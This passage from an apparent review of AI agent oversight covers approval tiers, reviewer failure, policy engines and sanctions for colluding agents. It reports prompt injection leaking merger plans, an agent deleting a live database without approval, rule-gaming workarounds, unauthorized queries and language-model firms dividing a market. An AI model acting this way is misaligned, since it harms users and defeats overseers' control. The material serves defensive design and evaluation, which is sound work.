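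Of the 41 incidents in the "forbid" tier, 26 involved medium or high autonomy. Bahidika concludes that the framework, if enforced, would most plausibly have prevented or greatly reduced the harm in these cases.

That conclusion is partly built into the method. The table puts every incident that the annotators coded as actual, tangible harm in the top tier, and these account for all 41 incidents. But a company has to choose a tier before it knows how an action will turn out. If an agent paid a thousand similar refunds and one of them ruined a seller, the table would class that one as forbidden and the harmless ones as automatic. The table also uses the system's autonomy instead of reversibility, which is one of the two properties that are supposed to determine the tier.

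The other 15 incidents in the top tier involved systems with low autonomy. Bahidika's table forbids these actions too, but the later analysis of what the framework would have changed treats them as "notify", without explaining the difference. Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action. Moving these systems to "notify" would therefore have reduced supervision, and the harm had occurred despite the approvals.

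The annotators did not always agree on how autonomous a system was. Bahidika measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For autonomy, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.78 between pairs of annotators, and one of the three pairs had only nine incidents in common. Agreement on the resulting tiers was somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.77. These figures measure agreement about what happened in an incident. A more useful test would measure whether two managers put the same action in the same tier before it is taken.

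Bahidika, the paper's only author, calls the pilot exploratory and says that other researchers should classify the incidents independently. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement and does not count the useful actions that the rules would have blocked. The pilot better supports the more modest claim that a company supervising only its most autonomous systems would have missed many incidents of severe harm. Of these incidents, 15 occurred at low autonomy, 11 at medium and 15 at high.

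### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched IMDA's framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the first in the world to give businesses comprehensive guidance on using agents responsibly. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5, which adds case studies and more advice on keeping reviewers attentive.

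The framework starts with limits, so that people have less to approve. A company should give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, have it follow a set procedure where one exists, and be able to take it offline. Nobody should be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt.

IMDA then suggests how to divide responsibility within a company. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams set minimum protections and test them by trying to break in. Employees who use the agents have to follow company policy and report problems. This division gives a court or regulator several people to question besides the employee who approved the agent's action. The company should settle obligations with outside suppliers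 by contract. If a supplier's product lacks features such as a log of tool calls, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

IMDA recommends approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- **High stakes**, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
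- **Limits set by the user**, such as a maximum price for purchases.

Unusual behaviour is a useful addition to Bahidika's tiers, because the same action can be routine or suspicious depending on the circumstances. A $45 refund is ordinary, but the shop might want to review one that the agent pays at 3 a.m. to a customer who has never bought anything.

In a new case study, the software company Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent finds the cause of the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining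 10%, such as security changes.

Dayos is right to ask whether review is realistic, since a rule that requires impossible reviews gives only an appearance of control. But the company seems too optimistic when it describes everything in its lowest tier as reversible. That tier includes requests for access to systems. If the agent gives an impostor access, Dayos can withdraw it the next day but can't retrieve the files the impostor has copied.

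### How often reviewers miss danger

Human approval can fail even when it is required at the right point. One reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation, for example, it has led people to follow bad advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems failed to flag. Another reason is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after many requests.

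In the largest recent test with agents, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

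The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Programmers might be more careful with their own code. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the fall during the session, because the stakes did not change.

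If the catch rate in the invented shop example were 13.6% instead of 50%, a clerk's review would be worth its cost only for refunds of about $550 or more. Refunds between $150 and $550 would be as risky as before, but the shop would need a different control for them, such as a cap on the amount.

More effort doesn't necessarily make reviewers effective. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the agent's work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A company that records only whether its reviewers are busy and confident could miss this kind of failure.

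Reviewers may also have too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. The reports can't establish how common such problems are, because people rarely report an agent that behaved well.

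*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later, while also trying to finish their own work. If an approval turns out badly, they may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

### Better requests and fewer of them

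Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers decide better with more information. They split 80 volunteers into four groups that judged the same kinds of request but saw different amounts of information. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
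| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version of the invoice example, the reviewer sees the user's rule quoted, along with the fact that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data, and must decide whether sending the attachment would break the rule. The table makes this version's advantage over a full log look more certain than it is. After adjustment, this version did 7.9 percentage points better, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. Both detailed versions also took about twice as long as the short description.

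Reviewers did much better here than in Anthropic's study, perhaps because half the requests were unsafe and reviewers soon learned to expect them. Unsafe requests are rare in ordinary work, so reviewers have less reason to stay alert. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display showing a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

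Agents can also ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys several methods already in use. Some products combine related actions into one request or ask for approval of a whole plan. Others let the agent work freely in a sealed environment and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions, so they seem to give plans more thought. They may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more that they could object to.

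Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, combines several of these remedies, according to IMDA. It reads files without asking, and a user's permission to edit them lasts for one session. It explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later one looks suspicious. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether each action can be undone, so that people can focus on those that can't.

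IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, to find out whether they are still paying attention. A low rejection rate may mean that the agent is good or that reviewers have stopped checking, so companies would still need to test reviewers with planted errors. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written reason for their decision, which at least makes it harder to approve an action without thinking.

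In version 1.5 of the framework, IMDA also advises companies to block an action by default if the supervisor can't be reached or no approval rule covers it. If a customer asked the refund agent for $380 at midnight, the refund would wait until a clerk arrived in the morning.

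## Rules that software checks before each action

The shop needs software that detects a midnight refund above the limit and keeps it from reaching the payment system until a clerk arrives. Engineers call such software a policy engine, and it compares each tool call with a written policy before the call takes effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine called FORGE, and most others follow similar steps.

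1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a $380 refund for order 118.
2. Software around the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system.
3. The engine gathers the facts that the policy refers to. These can include the details of the call, the identity of the person the agent is acting for, and what has happened so far in the task.
4. The engine evaluates the policy against those facts. In FORGE, a rule that forbids the call overrides any rule that permits it, and a default applies if no rule covers the call.
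5. If the policy allows the call, the software passes it on. If not, the engine blocks it and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can try something else. Some engines can also escalate a call, which means holding it until a person decides.

### Why the engine is separate from the model

If the shop put the policy in the agent's instructions instead, it would be only guidance, which a customer's email could override.

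Palumbo and colleagues tested both approaches on an agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. In one version, the agent's instructions told it not to leak confidential data. A document from an attacker presented the leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit, and in all five trials the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. When FORGE checked each call, the plans never leaked, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time. Five trials is a small sample.

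FORGE checks who the recipient is and which files the agent has read. The attacker's wording affects neither, so FORGE does not have to determine whether the document is truthful. This protection disappears if the agent can edit the policy or switch off the engine, so Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee excludes any policy that permits such changes. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) applies the same division of authority in simpler software without formal guarantees. The model proposes actions, and the application that runs it decides whether to carry them out, sometimes after asking the user.

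### What policy languages can express

A policy language is a notation precise enough for software to evaluate without guessing what the author meant. Languages differ mainly in how much of an agent's history a rule can refer to. The simplest rules look at one call at a time:

`allow refund(order, amount) if amount <= 50`

Progent, a policy system for agents, limits which tools an agent may use and which values it may give them. Cedar, Amazon's general language for access rules, uses facts such as a user's identity and groups and the properties of the record they want. These rules are easy to check, but the refund rule above would treat an eighth refund to the same customer exactly like the first. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, note that Progent has a language model read what the tools return and rewrite the rules during a task. Outside text can therefore influence the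 policy.

AgentSpec, a system from 2025, divides each rule into a trigger, a check and a response:

`when the agent calls refund, if amount > 50, ask a clerk`

The author of the rule can choose a response that suits the action, instead of having every violation end in a refusal. But Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to information held inside the tools, such as which card a customer originally paid with. Their own system, Agent-C, can look up that information, and it adds rules about the order of events:

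`before refund(order), require identify(customer) where customer = owner(order)`

One rule in Agent-C blocks a refund unless the agent has already identified the customer who owns the order. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, which looked up the original payment method, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

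Agent-C translates its rules and the record of past calls into logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the agent could still satisfy every rule after the proposed call. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close any file it opens, the agent may open a file because it can still close it later. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can also intervene while the model is writing the call and make it go back and write a different one.

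Sapien, from Tiffany and colleagues at Google, describes whole sequences of calls and carries data from one to the next. If a user asks an agent to pay their Acme invoice, the policy could be:

`list_invoices as found, then pay("Acme", amount) where amount is in found`

The agent cannot pay another company, invent an amount or pay before it reads the invoices. It also cannot pay twice, because the sequence contains only one payment. Like Sapien, Agent-C can compare a call with earlier results. However, its rules constrain particular actions, while a Sapien policy sets out everything the agent may do in one task.

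A language model writes a new Sapien policy for every request. The model's only input is the request and the tool descriptions, so an email that the agent reads later cannot change the policy. But for a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the model cannot write the full policy until the agent has fetched the list, so Sapien leaves a gap and fills it afterwards. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore add a harmful task, much as if they had edited the user's request.

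FORGE's rules can also refer to where information came from. This would help to catch the disguised invoice file that Hossain and colleagues describe. FORGE records which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each later step. A policy can then label information and pass the labels on:

```
tainted(x) if x came from an untrusted source
tainted(x) if x depends on y and tainted(y)
deny send(x) if the recipient is external and tainted(x) and secret(x)
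```

The label `secret` spreads the same way as `tainted`. The labels follow the data, so an agent cannot escape the rule by copying data through five files or handing it to another agent.

Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to a group of five agents that research the side effects of medicines. Each running copy of an agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. With written instructions alone, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, and with FORGE they made none. They reached the right answer in every trial in both cases.

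Most of these languages rely on the engine to predict what a call will do from its name and details. The engine cannot do this for commands that run a script, such as "python3 setup.py". *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and applies the policy to what the command is observed to do. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy permits them.

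In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

### A policy for deleting a storage volume

A company that wanted to prevent a repeat of the PocketOS deletion could write this policy:

```
allow delete(volume, credential) only if
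  environment: the volume belongs to the environment named in the task
               and to no other
  backup:      a backup less than 24 hours old exists in a separate system
  approval:    the volume's owner has approved this deletion
               during this task
  credential:  the credential's recorded purpose is this task
```

The environment clause would have blocked the deletion, because the agent was working in the staging environment and the volume held the live database. Without the words "and to no other", a volume that served both environments would pass the check. The approval clause would also have blocked the deletion, because the agent asked nobody. The credential clause would have blocked it too, because Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.

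The backup clause would have been less certain to block the deletion. Crane's three-month-old backup was far too old to pass, but an engine that had a record of the separate copies at Railway, the cloud provider, might have counted them and allowed it.

The table roughly compares how well each kind of language can express the four clauses. Engineers can often extend a language with custom checks, so the boundaries are not sharp.

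| Kind of rule | Environment | Backup | Approval | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call (Progent, Cedar) | Yes, if the engine receives the volume's environment | Only if other software looks up the backups first | Only as a stored yes or no | Yes, if the credential records its purpose |
| Trigger, check and response (AgentSpec) | Yes, on the same condition | Only with a custom check | Yes, by asking the owner when the agent tries to delete | Yes, on the same condition |
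| Order over time (Agent-C) | Yes, by looking it up | Yes, by looking it up | Yes, as an earlier event about the same volume | Yes, by looking it up |
| Sequences with data (Sapien) | Yes, if the agent looks up the volume first | Yes, if the agent lists the backups first | Leaves approval to separate software | Only if a tool reports the purpose |
| Origin of information (FORGE) | Yes, from an outside data source | Yes, from an outside data source | Yes, including which running agent received it | Yes, including where the agent found the credential |

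Even the simplest language could therefore have stopped the deletion if the engine knew which environment the volume belonged to or what the token was for. The richer languages would mainly have helped with approval, which depends on what happened earlier in the task. PocketOS's main problem was that it had no such check between the agent and its data.

The engine's location matters as much as the language. PocketOS's agent sent its command straight to Railway, so an engine that checked only an official "delete volume" tool would have missed it. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the engine intercepts every action that the policy covers. FORGE intercepts tool calls and the usual software for web requests, but an agent's code could still open a lower-level network connection that FORGE does not intercept.

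Railway is better placed to catch every deletion, because every command to delete its volumes must reach its servers. But Railway does not know what task a customer's agent is doing unless the credential carries that information, as a delegation token would. It would make sense for Railway to check the credential and for PocketOS to check the environment and approval. Either company could then stop the deletion if the other's check missed it.

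A policy that never mentions deletion could also have blocked the deletion. For a routine staging job, Sapien would probably have written a policy with no step for deleting a volume, and Sapien forbids any action outside the policy's sequence of steps. With Tether, PocketOS could have marked the file containing the token as sensitive and forbidden network requests after the agent read it. That rule would also have blocked many legitimate requests, and someone would have had to realise that the file held a dangerous token.

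### From ordinary language to formal rules

Companies usually write their policies in prose, which an engine can't evaluate directly. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) converts them in two stages.

1. **Formalise.** A language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools, and drafts formal rules.
2. **Validate.** People inspect the drafts and write any rules that are missing. They go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable clause about changing a record has at least one formal rule.

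An airline's policy might prohibit cancelling a reservation after the passenger has taken one of the flights. In simplified notation, the formal rule is:

`for every cancel(r), there is an earlier check_unflown(r) that returned true`

He and colleagues needed a few hours to encode the rules for each of three sets of tasks. They wrote 24 rules for an airline, 33 for a retailer and 41 for a mixture of office and programming work, including a ban on deletions in live systems. When they later audited their results, they found rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out.

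Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking the translation of a company's policy into formal rules in both directions, to confirm that every requirement in the policy has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the policy. A check may fail because the policy contains an ambiguity that nobody had noticed.

Language models can do much of the drafting. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a retailer's policy into rules for Agent-C. A small model working under the generated rules completed 42.11% of its tasks without a violation, the same as under handwritten rules. However, the test used only ordinary customers, so it might not reveal a missing rule that a dishonest customer could exploit.

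Even a fairly precise policy can lose conditions when it is turned into a formal rule. In one of He and colleagues' plans for cancelling reservations, an insured passenger qualifies only if the reason is health or weather, but their published formal rule on cancellations requires only that the passenger be insured. An engine that enforced only this rule would let insured passengers cancel because they had changed their minds.

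Vague words are harder to turn into formal rules. Suppose the shop's policy allows "reasonable" exceptions to the 30-day limit in "urgent" cases. A formal rule could replace "reasonable" with "up to 35 days", but it would refuse a customer who had spent two months in hospital and accept one who forgot. "Urgent" is as hard to define as the speeding driver's emergency. If a clerk marks a case as urgent, the engine can confirm that the clerk did so, but not that the case was urgent.

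The deletion policy also makes a choice of this kind by defining "recent" as 24 hours. That may be fine for a company's archive but not for a car-rental firm that takes hundreds of bookings a day. Because the number is definite, people can at least dispute it before an agent acts on it.

### Verified plans

An engine that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. Soteria is designed to prevent this by checking the agent's plan before the task starts.

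1. The agent's model writes the plan as a small program that includes every branch, such as what to do if a booking is more than 24 hours old.
2. An automated prover checks every path through the plan against the formal rules. It rejects a plan in which the agent could cancel a reservation without checking whether the passenger has flown.
3. The prover reports the fault and the model revises the plan, up to eight times.
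4. The agent then works through the plan, while a monitor still checks each call in case the agent departs from it. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way forward.

The plan also helps with steps required after an action, such as reading a file back to confirm that the agent saved it properly. Checking calls one at a time can block a forbidden step but can't make the agent take a required one.

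In one test, planning was much easier for the model when it could reuse small verified plans for common procedures such as refunds. The prover accepted 65 of 68 plans within the allowed number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote each plan from scratch.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested their systems on four sets of tasks. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service for a retailer and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. Toolathlon has long tasks that use ordinary office and programming software. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without the engine to the result with it.

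| System | Test and model | Violations or attacks | Tasks completed | Time or cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | τ-bench retail, Qwen3-32B | Broke a rule in 62% → 16% of tasks | 26% → 37% | 333 → 409 seconds |
| Agent-C | τ-bench retail, Qwen3-32B | Broke a rule in 62% → 0% of tasks | 26% → 53% | 333 → 480 seconds |
| Soteria | τ²-bench airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke a rule in 18% → 0% of tasks | 52% → 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
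| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks succeeded | 84% → 63% | 5.9 → 7.7 seconds |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% → 35% of attacks remained possible | Within 4% of the result without it | 548 → 679 seconds |

For AgentSpec, Agent-C and Soteria, a task counts as completed only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. The AgentSpec figures come from Kamath and colleagues, who wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison. The times for AgentSpec and Agent-C are averages over retail and airline tasks. The tests use different models and measures, so their results cannot be used to rank the five systems.

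The two zeros are also less impressive than they look, because Kamath and colleagues, and He and colleagues, counted violations of the same rules that their engines enforced. A working engine would score zero almost by definition. The more informative findings are that agents broke the rules so often without an engine and that they still completed tasks with one. Stronger models also broke rules without the engine. When Kamath and colleagues had simulated customers attempt 17 kinds of retail fraud and snooping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it.

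An engine can help an agent succeed because it explains why it blocked a call. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on τ²-bench with three leading models of early 2026. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, success was 31 percentage points higher than on the same tasks without FORGE. The typical check took less than a millisecond.

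Soteria's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with a smaller model and fewer attempts at each plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of tasks with no engine and 18.6% with Soteria. But with no engine, it finished only 11.6% of tasks without breaking a rule. Whether Soteria helped there depends on how much those rules matter to the user.

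Tiffany and colleagues used a much harsher test of security. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. For comparison, they tested a simple list of permitted tools for each task. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the list ruled out 83% to 87% of attacks, depending on the model, while Sapien ruled out 93% to 95%. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used the same tools as the task itself, the list ruled out only 32% and Sapien ruled out 65%.

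A list of permitted tools may therefore be good enough for simple jobs, especially as Sapien is slow. A model has to write each policy, so an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of recorded runs by programming agents. Tether blocked every attack, not counting those that went through systems it does not trace, such as databases, or those that broke no rule about the flow of data. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other.

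### What a formal guarantee leaves out

The designers of the Cedar engine have mathematically verified the procedure that evaluates its rules. Policies for Tether, another engine, are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so a company can prove, for example, that its policy never allows network access after an agent has read a sensitive file. This is useful because people can overlook loopholes in a long policy.

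But no proof can establish that the rules are the ones the company needed, or that the engine's data is correct. If someone had recorded PocketOS's live volume as part of staging, a verified engine would still have treated the environment clause as satisfied.

An agent can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. In a test without an engine, He and colleagues saw an agent use what they call "an unintended workaround". The agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation under the airline's policy, and then cancelled it. A rule that checks only the current class would permit this, so the airline would need another rule about upgrades made just before a cancellation.

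Rules about the meaning of text need a judge, which in an automated system is usually another language model. A Sapien policy can use one to check something narrow, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The judge receives only the two texts, and a wrong answer cannot loosen the other rules, so the email must still go to the right person. However, attacks that depended on the meaning of text made up 82% of those that Sapien could not rule out on AgentDojo, and 84% on Toolathlon. These are worst-case figures because Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could always fool the judge.

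Judges that review every call have had mixed results. In He and colleagues' airline test, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules 11 times whether or not it had a judge. In Kamath and colleagues' retail test, a judge made violations less common but cut the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed properly from 26% to 10%.

Formal rules can also obstruct legitimate work. One Sapien policy looked for the "London Luxury Hotel" named in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Tether may treat a file as confidential because the program that wrote it had also read a secret, even if the program copied none of the secret into the file.

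Stricter rules can make an agent much less useful while adding little security. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE's usual policy with one that forbade any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. The stricter policy reduced the rate of successful attacks from 0.9% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 63% to 33%.

A wrong refusal matters less when the agent has another way to do the job. On Toolathlon's long tasks, agents recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, only 31% of refused calls led to a permitted one, because Sapien had often blocked the change the user had asked for. In those cases, escalating the call to a person would be better than blocking it, since a person can easily see, for example, that "London Luxury" is the right hotel.

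## Rules backed by detection and sanctions

A policy engine can prevent harm only if there is a particular action to block. Suppose two independent sellers on the online shop's website both offer kettles and toasters, and each uses an AI agent to decide how much of each to stock. One agent gradually stops ordering toasters and the other stops ordering kettles. Each seller then has one product to itself and can charge more for it. The harm comes from the two agents' decisions combined. No single order was wrong, because sellers often drop products for good reasons, and the agents may never have exchanged a message.

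The shop could ban sellers from dropping products, but some would then have to stock goods they can't sell. It would do better to let sellers drop products, watch the pattern for several weeks, and penalise those that keep the market divided. The shop can't prevent agents from breaking such a rule, because it can't recognise a violation until the pattern exists.

Forecasts can also be too uncertain to justify blocking an action in advance. In Ghoroghi's hypothetical example, software in an office building blocks any command that might heat occupied rooms above 28°C, because the harm is immediate and falls on people who had no say in the command. The software doesn't block commands to protect the building's carbon budget, because a single command adds little carbon and forecasts of the amount are less reliable than forecasts of room temperature. Carbon is instead counted afterwards from meter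 readings, and an agent that keeps exceeding the budget may eventually be removed from the system.

### A grammar for rules

A rule backed by sanctions has to state a penalty as well as a duty. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divided the rules of human communities into five parts: who the rule applies to; whether they must, may or must not act; what the action is; when the rule applies; and the penalty for breaking it. They call a statement with all five parts a rule. They call it a norm if it lacks only the penalty, and a shared strategy, meaning something people tend to do, if it also lacks the "must", "may" or "must not".

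The table shows two rules in this form. The wastewater rule is an example from *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023). The market rule comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which uses the grammar to govern AI agents that run competing firms.

| Part | Wastewater rule | Market rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Owners of existing wastewater treatment plants | Any firm in the market |
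| Must, may or must not | Must | Must |
| What | Submit an operations and maintenance plan to the department | Choose its production quantities independently |
| When | Within a year of the rules taking effect, unless the plant has an exception | When a detector finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | The department will suspend the plant's licence | The firm's standing falls from "active" to "warning" |

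Laying out a rule like this makes mistakes easier to see. Read literally, the market rule requires firms to act independently only after the detector has found evidence of collusion. The firms presumably always have that duty, and the evidence should trigger the penalty.

The "or else" in the wastewater rule is itself a rule, because it tells the department to suspend the licence. This leaves open what happens if the department does nothing. Yan and colleagues deal with the same problem in their example program by threatening to remove Bob, the agent who must apply the fine, if he doesn't apply it.

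The later paper *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that nearly every statement about how people should behave carries an implied "or else". The shop might ask agents to answer customers promptly without mentioning a penalty, but it would replace an agent that ignored the request. The distinction between rules and norms is clearer for software, which can apply only the penalties someone has written into it.

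### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attach their rules to a governance graph, a published, machine-readable list of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. The governance graph descends from the electronic institutions of the early 2000s. Their graph has five standings.

| Standing | What it means for the firm | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
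| Active | No restrictions | Evidence of collusion leads to a warning |
| Warning | A public notice that costs nothing | The warning expires, or continued evidence leads to fines |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and at least $200 | Two rounds of recovery earn a credit that lowers the fine, while persistent coordination leads to suspension |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | The firm returns to active |
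| Suspended | Cannot produce anything, for example for five rounds | The suspension ends and the firm returns to active |

The system applies the graph in every round of trading.

1. It publishes what each firm produced, the prices and the market shares.
2. A detector searches these figures for four signs of collusion: firms changing their output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The detector is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, so no language model has to judge the evidence.
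3. If the figures cross those thresholds, the detector opens a case, and a published procedure selects a change of standing.
4. A controller checks that the graph allows this change from the firm's current standing. It then applies the change and records the evidence in a log that accepts only new entries.
5. Each firm's agent receives a notice with its own standing, any fines, advice on how to recover, and the other firm's standing.

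The controller can make only the changes listed in the graph, so nobody can invent a punishment partway through. The firms can choose any quantities, except during a suspension. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the same graph to work for auctions or online forums with a different detector, but have not yet tested this.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a firm expects to earn π_N a round if the firms compete and π_C if they divide the market. Its gain from collusion is

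Δπ = π_C − π_N

If collusion leads to a sanction with probability *p*, and the sanction costs the firm *S*, it can expect π_C − *pS* from colluding. Competition is at least as profitable if π_N ≥ π_C − *pS*, which rearranges to

*pS* ≥ Δπ

This is the reverse of the condition for breaking a norm in Yan and colleagues' survey, with the extra profit as the gain.

For example, a firm might earn $1,440 a round by competing and $1,800 by dividing the market, a gain of $360. A fine of 35% of that profit would cost it $630. If the detector catches collusion in 40% of rounds, the expected fine is only $252, so collusion still pays. Raising the fine to 75% of profit makes the expected fine $540, which is more than the gain. The 35% fine would also be enough if the detector caught collusion in more than 57% of rounds.

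The gain and the penalty must cover the same period. If the detector needs five rounds of evidence, the firm has gained $1,800 by then, and with a 40% chance of detection the sanction would have to cost $4,500. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the gain for one round but the probability for a whole monitoring period, so their formula understates the necessary penalty when that period is longer than a round. Their graph also begins with a warning that carries no penalty. This is fairer to an innocent firm, but it lets a colluding firm keep its gains up to that point.

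The condition does not require agents to care about the rule, only to respond to expected profit, which language models may not do reliably.

### The market experiment

To test the graph, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adapted an earlier experiment in which two AI firms divided a market without being told to. Each firm can make up to 100 units a round of two products, A and B, combined. The firms compete in a Cournot market, where both choose their quantities at the same time and the price of each product falls as total output rises.

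A language model runs each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. It sees up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits, and keeps notes on its strategy, but it can't send messages to the other firm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **No rules.** The firms simply pursue profit.
- **A written prohibition.** Each model's instructions ban collusion, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. They warn that someone may monitor its decisions, but nobody applies a penalty.
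- **Sanctions.** The governance graph is in force, and each firm receives a notice every round.

The runs used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each arrangement, for a total of 90 per arrangement. A rating from 0 to 4 measured how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, relative to a competitive market.

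| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition had inconsistent effects. It raised the average rating from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, but lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast. Sanctions produced the lowest average in all six pairings. A statistical test that treats each pairing as one observation gives a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings.

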